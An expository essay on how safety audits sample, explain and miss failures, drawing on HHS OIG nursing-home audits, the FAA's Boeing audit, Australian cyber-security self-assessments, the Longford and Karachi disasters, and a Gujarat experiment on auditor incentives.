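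Auditors cannot use a judgement sample to estimate results for homes they did not visit. If 18 of 20 hand-picked homes fail, that does not show that 90% of the state's homes would fail. Likewise, the eight-state audits found that 150 of 154 homes fell short, but this result applies only to those 154 homes. GAO prefers statistical sampling when auditors need a sample that represents the whole, and accepts a targeted selection when they do not.

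### The 2026 audit of emergency power

Auditors can use the two methods in sequence. During the eight-state inspections, they noticed many generators that were more than 30 years old, so HHS OIG planned a new audit to look into this. This time it used a random sample so that it could draw conclusions about the whole country.

HHS OIG divided the 15,115 homes that took part in Medicare or Medicaid in September 2023 into three groups, based on the Federal Emergency Management Agency's rating of natural-hazard risk in their state or territory. It then drew a random sample from each group.

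| Risk in the home's state or territory | Homes | Sampled | With at least one deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3,373 | 30 | 20 |
| Medium | 7,395 | 40 | 30 |
| Low | 4,347 | 30 | 22 |
| Total | 15,115 | 100 | 72 |

An estimated 10,983 American nursing homes, or 73%, had a deficiency in their emergency power, with a 90% confidence interval of 65% to 80%. This total combines two thirds of the high-risk group, three quarters of the medium-risk group and about 73% of the low-risk group. It differs slightly from the unweighted figure of 72% because the groups differ in size.

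The 72 homes had 119 deficiencies between them. Of these, 71 concerned maintenance, including 42 cases of incomplete records, 18 of less than three days' fuel, and 9 of logs that did not track whether the generator took over within ten seconds. Another 38 concerned coverage. Generators at 33 homes did not power all the required circuits, three homes could not document what theirs powered, and two had no generator. The remaining 10 deficiencies were generators at least 40 years old, six of them at least 50.

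Not all of these broke a rule. CMS does not require three days of fuel or set an age limit for generators, and HHS OIG says it took both criteria from industry practice. In its earlier eight-state audits, the same office declined to hold homes to three days of fuel. At least 54 of the 72 homes would remain on the list if HHS OIG dropped both criteria, because all ten homes with very old generators also had some other deficiency and at most 18 homes could have been listed for fuel alone.

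It is less clear what the audit established about whether the generators work. The auditors visited 95 of the homes between May and July 2024, interviewed staff and read maintenance records going back to October 2023. HHS OIG does not list trial runs among its methods. The auditors counted a deficiency when a monthly test was missing from the log. That was the right rule for a missing record, but some of those homes may have run the test without recording it. A home with perfect records could also have had a generator that would not start. HHS OIG counted missing tests as one deficiency per home, however many months were missing, so the 73% is the share of homes with a problem and not a deviation rate for tests. HHS OIG also does not say whether the homes knew the auditors were coming. If they did, some may have filled their tanks first, in which case low fuel was more common than the 18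 cases suggest.

The explanation for the shortfalls rests on what nursing-home officials told the auditors, which is the weakest kind of evidence. The officials said that frequent turnover of managers and staff had led to the maintenance problems, and that a lack of resources explained the old generators and missing circuits. Both explanations are plausible, but the officials had an interest in the answer, and HHS OIG reports no comparison of turnover between homes that passed and homes that failed. Its only recommendation was that CMS share the report with nursing homes and emphasise the importance of emergency power. CMS agreed, but HHS OIG still lists the recommendation as unimplemented, with an update due on 27 October 2026.

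### Controls that must not fail once

A tolerable rate of 5% is reasonable for missed monthly generator tests. If staff miss one, the generator goes unchecked for another month, but the next test will probably reveal any fault. The same rate would be too high for failures in real power cuts, because losing emergency power in even one out of twenty could kill people. In 2017, after Hurricane Irma, 12 residents of a Florida nursing home died from extreme heat because the home had lost power and had no emergency supply to cool the building.

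The auditor can put a lower tolerable rate into the formula, but the required sample soon becomes too large to be practical. At 95% confidence, a tolerable rate of 1% requires 299 occasions without a failure, 0.1% requires 2,995, and 0.01% requires 29,956, which is almost five years of the company's monthly tests. Real emergencies are much rarer than tests. If the company's generators worked during all 20 of last year's power cuts, the auditor could rule out only failure rates above about 14% at the same confidence level.

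Random samples also represent ordinary conditions, but dangerous failures may happen in unusual ones. A generator that starts every month in mild weather may stall on the coldest night of the year, when the building most needs heat. The problem is worse when the danger comes from a person, because an intruder does not pick targets at random. If 5,999 of a company's 6,000 user accounts are secure, he can get in through the remaining one. The isolation of an AI model under test can fail in the same way, since one open connection may be enough to defeat it.

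For such controls, auditors must rely less on counting. They can check every account or connection instead of a sample, which is often feasible when a computer does the checking. They can test under severe conditions. The fire-protection standards, for example, require a four-hour run under load every three years in addition to the monthly half hour. Auditors can also ask what happens when the control fails. A home whose residents depend on breathing equipment should have charged batteries beside the beds, and an auditor can inspect all of them.

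## What the audits find and how they explain the shortfalls

Auditors have examined basic safety controls at nursing homes, in aircraft factories and on government computer networks. In all three, they found that organisations often lacked controls the rules already required, but the auditors had more trouble establishing why.

### Nursing homes in eight states

Between January 2018 and November 2019, auditors from the HHS Office of Inspector General made unannounced visits to 154 nursing homes in eight states. They found 2,233 areas of noncompliance, an average of 14.5 per home. Only four homes met every requirement, two in Texas and two in North Carolina.

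| Subject | Areas of noncompliance |
|---|---|
| Exits, fire barriers and smoke partitions | 416 |
| Emergency communications plans | 331 |
| Fire detection and suppression | 268 |
| Training on emergency plans, and tests of them | 245 |
| Emergency plans | 229 |
| Plans for evacuation, sheltering and tracking residents | 194 |
| Lifts and electrical equipment | 163 |
| Emergency supplies and power | 140 |
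| Storage of hazardous materials | 124 |
| Smoking policies and fire drills | 107 |
| Carbon monoxide detectors | 12 |
| Systems for residents to call staff | 4 |

Some of the problems auditors found could have killed people at any time. They included fire exits that would not open, smoke detectors without batteries and improperly stored petrol. At one home in Iowa, staff did not routinely test the sprinklers because a leak made testing impossible. A federal inspector judged that residents were at risk of serious injury or death, and the home began a fire watch, in which staff continuously patrol the building for smoke and flames. Other problems were in the paperwork, such as an emergency plan that lacked contact details for residents' doctors. The total of 2,233 counts all these problems equally, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous a home was.

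The results also varied widely between states. Auditors found about 21 problems per home in New York and 9 in Florida. They found 159 problems with exits and barriers at 20 homes in Texas, but only 12 at 15 homes in Illinois. Yet they found 47 problems with evacuation plans in Illinois and none in Texas. Homes in the two states may really differ that much, or the teams may have looked harder at different things or counted problems differently, since each state had its own audit.

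HHS OIG gave four main causes: weak oversight by the homes' managers, staff turnover, weak oversight by the state agencies that inspect homes, and no mandatory fire safety training. State agencies must inspect each home at least every 15 months. They may inspect homes with repeated deficiencies more often, but they rarely had the resources to do so regularly. CMS agreed that funding was a problem. Complaint investigations grew by more than 5,500 between 2015 and 2019 while funding stayed at $397 million, and many states could not match private-sector salaries. CMS offered a 32-hour course on the fire code, but homes did not have to send staff to it.

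In HHS OIG's 2026 audit of emergency power, most homes again fell short and officials again blamed turnover.

### Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a new Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed through 14,000 feet. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening in the fuselage that some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. The aircraft landed safely and nobody was seriously hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reached the preliminary conclusion that four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory (Michigan Public, 2024).

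The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then spent six weeks auditing 737 MAX production at Boeing and at Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage. The FAA announced "multiple instances" in which the companies had failed to make sure their work met quality standards. It gave the companies a summary of its findings but did not publish that summary, as the Associated Press reported in *Boeing audit turns up ‘multiple instances’ of ‘non-compliance issues,’ FAA says* (2024).

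The public figures come from an FAA presentation that the New York Times saw. According to Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024), Boeing failed 33 (37%) of the 89 "product audits" the FAA carried out there, which looked at aspects of the production process. Spirit failed seven of 13. (According to FLYING's *FAA Boeing Audit Illuminates 737 Production Issues*, Spirit failed six, but other accounts give six as the number it passed.) The presentation also listed 97 instances of alleged noncompliance at Boeing, according to TipRanks, an investors' news site.

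Boeing failed a check involving the door plug. Auditors found five problems when they examined the same component at Spirit, which failed the check on installing it, according to BusinessLIVE (2024). FAA head Mike Whitaker said the problems went beyond paperwork and included how the factory managed its tools and the order in which workers did their jobs. The order matters because later work can hide earlier work. For example, an inspector cannot see whether bolts are in place once a cabin wall covers them.

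A failure rate of 37% is hard to interpret without a comparison, and the published figures cover no other manufacturer. The FAA told FLYING that the audit went "above and beyond" its standard inspections, so it may have found more problems partly because it was more thorough. The figures also do not separate minor failures, such as a misplaced tool, from serious ones, such as a missing bolt. They do show that problems in the process were not limited to the door plug.

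The FAA gave the public no causes. The missing bolts are a condition, and to explain them investigators have to learn why nobody fitted them and why nobody noticed before the aircraft left the factory. The obvious starting point is the records of the work, but the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate hearing that Boeing had stonewalled her agency's request for documentation. The FAA was also badly placed to judge whether its own oversight of the two factories was a cause.

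### Cyber security in the Australian government

Most Australian government departments and agencies must reach level two on all eight controls of the Essential Eight, and they assess their own compliance every year. Until July 2022, the government required only four of the eight, known as the Top Four. The ANAO has repeatedly compared agencies' self-assessments with what its auditors could confirm.

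The fullest comparison of agencies' self-assessments with audit findings is in the Australian National Audit Office's *Cyber Security Strategies of Non-Corporate Commonwealth Entities*, which covered self-assessments for 2018–19. None of the seven agencies whose controls the auditors examined had fully implemented the Top Four. Three had claimed to have fully implemented at least one of the four, and two of those three were wrong. The prime minister's department had overstated how well it restricted administrators' privileges, and the Attorney-General's Department had overstated how well it patched operating systems. At the time, the Attorney-General's Department also administered the government's security rules and explained them to other agencies.

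Results from other years are mixed. In a 2017–18 audit, the Australian National Audit Office found that two of three agencies had assessed themselves accurately. In a later round, five of 18 agencies claimed the required level but only one had appropriate evidence, according to iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year*. In the next round, two of 19 agencies made the claim and both could support it, according to iTnews' *Cyber basics still beyond fed gov as Essential Eight mandate looms*. Across the four rounds, auditors checked 13 claims and could not confirm seven. The claims differed in kind, and an agency without evidence may still have had the control in place. But a minister who read only the self-assessments would have had little way to tell which were accurate.

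The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) has since audited the department that runs the Australian parliament's computer network, which has 4,817 users and almost 11,000 devices. Hackers broke into that network in 2019. The ANAO's *Management of cyber security in the Department of Parliamentary Services* concluded that the department's basic controls were only "partly effective". Seven of the eight controls were below the required level, according to IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight*. The department relied instead on substitutes, called compensating controls, but these did not cover all its systems. It also had little evidence for its earlier self-assessments, although it had tested its controls for the most recent one.

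Official statistics can include these substitutes. The Australian Signals Directorate reported that 22% of government bodies reached level two in 2025, up from 15% in 2024, "when compensating controls were considered". Under a separate reporting system, 92% achieved an overall rating of effective compliance with the government's security rules, which also cover matters such as buildings and staff vetting. The Australian National Audit Office's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* (2026) found that only one of 22 large agencies required to comply reported fully meeting level two on all eight controls as of June 2025, down from five a year earlier. These figures cover different groups and requirements, so they can all be correct. The last figure is based on self-assessments, and the audit office noted that it can fall because agencies changed how they assess themselves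 or because the requirements became stricter.

### The causes that auditors name

The explanations from the three fields overlap. The table sorts them and shows how directly each body of audits supports them.

| Cause | Nursing homes | Boeing and Spirit | Australian agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear responsibility | Some state inspectors left detectors to other agencies | Nothing published | Coordinating group did not meet; confusion in one state's health service |
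| Staff turnover | Auditors name it | Nothing published | Auditors name it at the parliamentary department |
| Lack of training | Auditors name it | Nothing published | Auditors do not stress it |
| Lack of resources | Auditors name it for state inspectors | Nothing published | Agencies blame old technology |
| Schedule pressure | Auditors do not name it | Nothing published | Auditors do not name it |
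| Weak internal checking | Auditors name it | Missing bolts suggest it | Auditors confirmed it by testing |
| Weak outside oversight | Auditors name it | FAA did not publish a view | Auditors found that nobody verified self-assessments |

The Australian audits contain the strongest evidence of unclear responsibility. At the parliamentary department, the group that was supposed to coordinate cyber security had not met during the 12 months the auditors examined, and key policies were incomplete or unapproved. The department also served politicians, their staff and other parliamentary departments, but had limited ability to apply controls to some of them. Information Age describes a similar problem in New South Wales, where auditors found that poor coordination by the state's health technology agency had left local health districts confused about their duties.

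Staff turnover is one explanation for the shortfalls in two of the three fields. The parliamentary department lost many of its technology staff over 18 months, and the ANAO said this made risk harder to manage. A nursing home can have the same problem when the only worker who tests its generator leaves.

Agencies often blame old technology, which may not support modern controls and costs money to replace. According to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*, 59% of government bodies said in 2025 that old technology affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight. The auditors don't mention schedule pressure in their published explanations, although it is a common explanation for poor factory work. In Boeing's case, that may be only because the FAA kept its explanation private.

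The best evidence of weak internal checking comes from auditors who tested the checks. The Attorney-General's Department must remove people's access to its systems on the day they no longer need it, usually the day they leave. It had a written procedure for reviewing whether this had happened, but in 2024–25 the Australian National Audit Office found that the reviews were late. The department agreed to improve them. A year later, auditors found that it was still not removing leavers' access promptly and that the review meant to catch these cases was not working. Some people had used the department's financial system after they left. At the environment department, auditors had earlier found that some people who reviewed privileged users' activity could review their own.

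The strongest evidence of weak outside oversight again comes from Australia. When the ANAO examined the 2018–19 self-assessments, none of the three bodies responsible for cyber policy had a process for verifying them. According to the Department of the House of Representatives' *Audit Committee concludes Commonwealth Financial Statements inquiry*, the chair of a parliamentary committee later cited the Auditor-General's finding of a "persistent optimism bias" in these reports and urged the government to consider having someone check them.

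### Do the causes explain the shortfalls?

An auditor could investigate whether turnover causes safety shortfalls in nursing homes by comparing turnover at homes that comply with turnover at homes that don't. The eight-state audits provide little basis for this comparison, because 150 homes fell short and only four didn't.

Four compliant homes are too few to show that stable staffing improves safety, even if all four have it. Suppose half of all homes have stable staff and stability has no effect on safety. The chance that all four compliant homes would have stable staff is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%. Researchers often want a chance below 5% before they take a pattern seriously, so even a perfect pattern would narrowly miss that threshold. The auditor would also be testing several causes of poor safety at once. If there were four, each absent from half of homes and unrelated to the others,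 the chance that at least one would be absent from all four compliant homes by luck is about 23%.

HHS OIG published no such comparison. Its summary of the eight audits lists discussions with CMS officials among its methods, but does not explain how auditors determined the causes of the homes' shortfalls. If they relied on interviews, as auditors did in the 2026 audit, a manager who had neglected fire safety for years could have blamed turnover.

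The problem is worse because the auditors chose homes partly for their poor records. If turnover is high throughout the industry, auditors who visit mostly poor performers will find it alongside shortfalls almost everywhere, but they would also have found it at good homes.

When the auditors call the lack of mandatory training a cause, they are partly describing the remedy they prefer. CMS did not require the training anywhere, so the lack of a requirement cannot explain why one home had more problems than another. The auditors may well be right that training would help, but CMS never tried requiring it, and the HHS Office of Inspector General closed the recommendation as unimplemented in March 2026.

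Some shortfalls may also have occurred because the rules were new, an explanation HHS OIG does not list. Homes had until 15 November 2017 to comply with expanded emergency-preparedness requirements, and the first visits began less than two months later. Auditors found 8.8 emergency-preparedness deficiencies per home in the five states where visits ended in 2018, and 5.2 in the three where visits ended in 2019. Fire and general safety deficiencies hardly differed between the two groups, at 7.2 and 7.0 per home.

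One would expect this pattern if homes were still catching up with their new planning duties. However, eight states are too few to confirm that explanation, and two of them account for much of the difference. Without Illinois in the earlier group and Texas in the later one, the gap shrinks from 3.6 deficiencies per home to 1.7. CMS also updated its fire rules on the same timetable. Still, the newness of the duties is a plausible explanation alongside staff turnover, and it would call for a different response. Homes that are catching up need time and perhaps advice, but that won't stop homes that keep losing staff from falling behind again.

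There is a similar dispute about why Australian agencies overstate their cyber security. They may be too optimistic, but they may also have misunderstood the rules. In its 2017–18 audit, the ANAO warned that flaws in the Essential Eight model of the time could lead agencies to overstate their compliance inadvertently. It later recommended clearer guidance on how two overlapping sets of maturity levels fitted together. If confusion were the main cause, some agencies should have rated themselves too low, whereas optimism should produce mistakes almost entirely in the agencies' favour. But the auditors mostly checked agencies that claimed to have met a requirement, and those claims could only be wrong by overstating compliance. To tell the two explanations apart, the auditors would need to check a random sample of ratings, including low ones.

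The evidence that old technology holds agencies back is also suggestive but weak. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Australian government bodies that blamed old technology fell from 71% to 59%, while the share that reached level two rose from 15% to 22%. If old systems hold agencies back, replacing them should produce this result. But these are totals from only two years, and the agencies that replaced their systems may not be the ones that improved. According to the official explanation, the share at level two had fallen earlier because the Australian Signals Directorate tightened the requirements in November 2023, so part of the later rise may be agencies catching up with the stricter test.

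Weak internal checking is the explanation with the best direct evidence, but it explains less than it seems to. A manager who walks the corridors every morning will find a laundry cart blocking an exit within a day. Without that check, the cart may stay until an auditor arrives, but the missing check doesn't explain why someone put it there. The lack of checking also needs explaining, and the cause might be turnover, money or a manager who thought it was someone else's job. An auditor has to stop tracing causes somewhere, and a sensible place is the nearest cause that the organisation can fix and that would bring the problem back if left alone.

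Outsiders often have to take the auditors' explanations on trust, because auditors can have good reasons to withhold the details needed to test them. The FAA withheld details of its audit because the investigation was continuing. The ANAO left technical details out of its report on the 2018–19 self-assessments because attackers could use them, and gave them privately to the agencies.

### What stronger evidence would look like

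The simplest improvement would be to visit good homes on purpose. CMS has inspection results for about 15,600 homes. Auditors could choose 100 with clean records and 100 with poor ones, matched by state and size, and measure turnover from payroll records instead of asking managers. If 70 of the poor homes and 50 of the good ones had high turnover, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Auditors could also compare homes they have already visited, such as those that had five deficiencies and those that had 30, which would give them far more information than comparing passes and failures.

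Such a comparison can still mislead if something else causes both turnover and shortfalls. A home that is short of money, for example, may lose staff because it pays badly and may also put off repairs. Auditors could use dates to separate the two explanations. If a home's generator tests stop in the month its maintenance worker leaves, and the same thing happens at one home after another, turnover is a much better explanation than lack of money, which would rarely begin in that same month. Auditors already read the logs, so they would need only the dates when staff left.

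Auditors should also record the likely cause of each problem and how they knew it. A single list of four causes cannot apply equally to 2,233 problems as different as a propped-open fire door and an unsuitable generator. With a cause recorded for each problem, readers might see, for example, that turnover explained most of the outdated phone lists but few of the damaged fire barriers.

The FAA could run the same product audits on other Boeing production lines, or repeat them on the 737 MAX line after a change in staffing or production rate. A change in the failure rate would show more about the factory than a single figure from the weeks after an accident, though it would not prove what caused the missing bolts.

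The strongest evidence comes from changing a suspected cause and measuring the effect. CMS already inspects a limited number of poorly performing nursing homes every six months instead of every 15 months. These homes enter the programme when their records are especially bad, so some would probably improve anyway. If more homes qualify than CMS can afford to inspect this often, it could pick the entrants by lottery and compare them with the homes that missed out. The pandemic is a cruder test of outside oversight, since 71% of homes had gone at least 16 months without a standard inspection by the end of May 2021. But it also disrupted staffing, training and almost everything else that might affect safety.

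Training would be easier to test. Sending one person from each of the 15,600 homes on the 32-hour course would take about half a million hours of staff time. CMS could first recruit 300 homes, choose half by lottery to take the course, and then send auditors to all 300 who did not know which homes had taken it. The training would take 4,800 hours, and CMS would learn whether it led to fewer blocked exits.

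## Why audits pass organisations that are unsafe

An honest auditor may approve a dangerous organisation because her checklist has little to do with the danger. Another may see the danger but keep quiet or invent answers because she depends on the organisation for her income. A better checklist would address only the first problem, while changing who pays the auditor would address only the second.

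### Paperwork and hazards

Suppose an auditor notices that forklift trucks in a warehouse pass close to people on foot. She could ask the company to put up a barrier or revise its traffic plan. Either would be a corrective action, a step the company agrees to take after the audit and can later report as complete. But the barrier keeps trucks away from people, while the revised plan does so only if it changes where people walk or drive.

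In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae examined 327 corrective actions from audits. The paper's subtitle describes audits as providing "comfort rather than treatment" for serious safety problems. The audits had only a weak connection to physical improvements in safety, and on the podcast The Safety of Work, Hutchinson called some of them "very poorly calibrated" for exploring day-to-day work and its risks.

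Corrective actions are an imperfect measure of what an audit achieves. Some paperwork protects people, such as a written procedure that keeps a nursing home's generator tests going after the worker responsible leaves. A manager may also unlock a fire door in front of the auditor, and the audit report may then contain no corrective action. Hutchinson answered "Possibly, but it depends" to the question of whether audits improve the safety of work.

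Official guidance can also lead inspectors to focus on paperwork. *State Survey Agencies Need Additional Guidance to Assess Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness Programs*, a 2025 report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that federal guidance for state inspectors concentrated more on which documents to collect than on how to assess their contents. An inspector who followed it could confirm that a nursing home had an evacuation plan without checking whether the bus company named in the plan had agreed to transport residents.

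A quarter of the state agencies said their inspectors typically lacked expertise in emergency preparedness when hired. These inspectors most need guidance on assessing a plan's contents, because they cannot easily tell a good plan from a bad one. Nearly half the agencies reported success with practices that went beyond the federal guidance, such as using additional tools. CMS agreed to a recommendation to provide instructions for assessing the documents, but HHS OIG lists it as unimplemented.

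Accident investigators often conclude that an audit should have revealed the danger. *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) collects such statements from 44 reports on major accidents and sorts the failures into nine kinds. Some auditors misjudged how serious a threat was, and others did too little about known problems that were getting worse. Some concentrated on paperwork at the expense of operations, and some "failed silently", missing a threat while praising the organisation's performance. Some organisations were also confused about the purpose and scope of their audits.

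These reports show how audits can fail but not how often they do. Every organisation in the sample had a major accident, and the investigators knew what had caused it when they judged the auditors. An audit that prevented an accident by leading a company to replace a corroded pipe would not appear in the sample.

### The Longford gas plant

On 25 September 1998, an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Victoria, Australia, killed two workers and seriously injured eight. According to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*, the accident affected an estimated 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost about $1.3 billion.

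Esso managed safety through a set of procedures called the Operations Integrity Management System. Earlier that year, auditors from Esso's parent company, Exxon, had carried out an internal audit of how well Esso had put the system into practice, and had reported favourably.

The accident began when pumps stopped circulating the warm oil that normally heated a heat exchanger, a vessel in which one fluid warms another. Without the oil, the vessel became so cold that its steel turned brittle. When workers restored the flow, the vessel ruptured and released flammable vapour and liquid. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, concluded that the ultimate cause was Esso's failure to give its employees the knowledge to deal with these events.

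Esso had never carried out a hazard and operability study on Gas Plant No. 1. In such a study, engineers go through a plant section by section and ask what would happen if a flow, temperature or pressure departed from its intended value, for example if the warm oil stopped flowing. Exxon's internal report on the accident found that a detailed study might have identified the hazard of very cold liquids, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon: study might have identified Longford hazard* (1999). This admission is more credible because Exxon had little to gain from it, but a study might still have missed the danger.

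The commissioners called Esso's management system repetitive, circular and impenetrable, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster*. Clarke (2000), in a paper for a mining safety conference, summarised the criticism that the system had become an end in itself. People at Esso treated improvements to the system as improvements in safety, and working on it distracted them from more obvious precautions. An auditor who judged how well Esso ran the system would also have been measuring the system rather than safety.

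A physical inspection would probably not have revealed the danger of brittle steel, because the heat exchanger was normally warm and nobody could safely have let it freeze as a test. But an auditor who asked to see the hazard study for each plant on the site would have learned within an hour that one of the studies did not exist. That check requires only paperwork, so the Exxon auditors' mistake was failing to follow up the absence of the most important document, rather than reading documents in the first place.

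Interviewing operators could also have revealed the problem. According to Clarke, a former plant manager maintained that operators knew the loss of warm oil was dangerous, but their statements and their actions on the day did not support him. An auditor who interviewed only the manager would have left reassured. If she had asked three operators on different shifts what they would do when the oil stopped, she would probably have had a finding.

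Incident reports were less useful because, according to Clarke, the problems with supervision included a failure to report process upsets and a lack of attention to alarms. If staff don't report upsets, a plant's records show few incidents even when many occur. An auditor could test for this by comparing the control room's alarm records for one month with the incidents staff reported that month.

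*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, takes a similar lesson from the engineering of dangerous systems. It recommends that auditors check not only whether policies exist but also whether the organisation has a culture of looking for hidden weaknesses before they cause incidents. That is a sensible aim, but two auditors could easily disagree about a company's culture, and would be less likely to disagree about how its alarms compare with its reports.

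Two other weaknesses at Longford were easier to see. The Lloyd's Market Association (2025), which represents insurers, notes that the plant lacked valves that operators could close remotely to cut off fuel, which led to widespread damage. Esso had also moved its senior engineers to Melbourne several years earlier, so operators could consult them less easily and the engineers understood less about the plant's problems. An auditor could have established both facts in a day by walking round the plant and reading a staff list. But to report them as shortfalls, she would have needed criteria that required such valves or on-site engineers.

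### The Ali Enterprises factory

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had issued the factory a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) describes the certificate as the result of an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documentation.

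Two inspectors visited a Pakistani factory on behalf of Social Accountability International, a New York nonprofit, and concluded that it met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages. A fire later trapped hundreds of workers in the building, which had barred windows and one open exit, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*.

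RINA replied that the factory had met the standard at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire. It said that photographs taken afterwards and an analysis of the company's actions appeared to show substantially different conditions. Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* put the visit in August, which would leave less time for conditions to change. RINA may be right about the doors, since a manager can unlock them for a visit and lock them again that evening. The window bars are harder to explain this way, because factories don't usually fit bars in the weeks after an audit, and inspectors could have seen any existing bars from outside.

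People in Karachi also disagreed about the cause of the fire. Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012* reported that a labour advocate, Karamat Ali, claimed the factory had kept chemicals in the basement and sealed its exits and windows, while a former president of the industrial area's association blamed sabotage. This dispute does not matter much for auditors, because workers need to get out whether a fire starts by accident or by arson, and an auditor can test the exits without predicting how a fire will start.

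She could have arrived unannounced during a shift, walked every escape route and tried every door. She could then have asked the manager to sound the alarm, and timed how long the workers took to leave. The factory would have lost perhaps half an hour of production. If all but one of the exits were locked on an ordinary working day, this test would almost certainly have shown it.

The factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, had relied on earlier audits. KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) says that an independent third party audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, "until no fire safety findings were left". This was reasonable if the owners repaired something after each visit. But repeated audits give an unsafe factory several chances to pass. Suppose each audit has a 30% chance of missing the problems, and the owners repair nothing. The chance that at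 least one of four audits finds no problems is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. An auditor who returns after a failure should therefore look for evidence of each repair, and search harder because of the earlier failures.

An article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre argues that certification left neither the owners nor KiK with an incentive to improve safety. The SA8000 certificate was issued only three weeks before the fire, so it could have had this effect only briefly. The argument applies better to the clean audit of December 2011, which could have reassured the owners and KiK for nine months.

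Money might also have influenced the result. Pakistan Today reported that Social Accountability International received much of its financing from corporations, but this doesn't show that the two inspectors ignored anything they saw. To learn whether payment changes what auditors report, researchers have to vary the payment and separately measure the conditions being audited.

### The market for audits in Gujarat

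*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had required its most polluting industrial plants to submit one every year since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the state regulator.

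The scheme had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to get a new certificate from the regulator every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could remove the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and people from the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

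Many auditors apparently charged too little to take all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480 at the time. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees.

A simple sum shows what tempted them. An auditor who invents a passing result saves the cost of the measurements, *c*, and keeps a client whose future business is worth *V* to her. She also runs a risk, *q*, that someone will expose her, in which case she loses an amount *L*. Honesty is the more profitable choice only if

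q × L > c + V

The researchers put the additional cost of doing the work at about 26,000 rupees. If the client's future business is worth another 20,000 and the risk of exposure is 2%, an auditor's loss if caught would have to exceed 46,000 ÷ 0.02, or 2.3 million rupees, for an honest audit to be more profitable. But a team that audits 15 plants a year at 24,000 rupees each takes in only 360,000, so even losing several years' income would not deter it.

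Auditors may favour their clients even without calculating that it is profitable. Duflo and colleagues cite the argument of Max Bazerman and his co-authors that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, an auditor may believe her own favourable report, and the threat of punishment will do little to change it.

### What happened when the plants no longer chose

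The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new auditing arrangement that lasted two years. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid the auditors from a central pool. The flat rate was 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy: the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

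Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the same colleges repeat readings at plants audited under the usual arrangement, without telling the auditors that this might happen. They could then compare the auditors' reported readings with the colleges' readings, taken at the same place soon afterwards.

| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
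| Colleges' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges' readings showed that 59% did. The auditors placed nearly three quarters of plants just below the limit, meaning between 75% and 100% of it. This is strong evidence that they invented readings, because an auditor who was unconsciously generous might round a doubtful reading down but would not put so many plants in the same narrow band.

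The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and the researchers found a similar improvement when they compared each firm's pollution reports under the two arrangements. The same firms therefore reported more truthfully when a plant could not dismiss them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

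About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new arrangement was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues think this was because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. About 10% of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once as a punishment in the year before the study, so owners had good reason to fear an accurate report. Where nobody punishes bad results, more honest audits might make reports more accurate without changing what the audited organisations do.

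### Which part of the change worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and pay for accuracy as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They found some evidence that pay for accuracy helped in the second year, but it came from comparisons that were not randomised.

They argue that the parts depend on one another. If the pool paid auditors well but nobody repeated the readings, a plant could still bribe its auditor. If colleges repeated the readings but plants kept choosing their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. If auditors were assigned at random but paid less than the work cost, they would still skip measurements.

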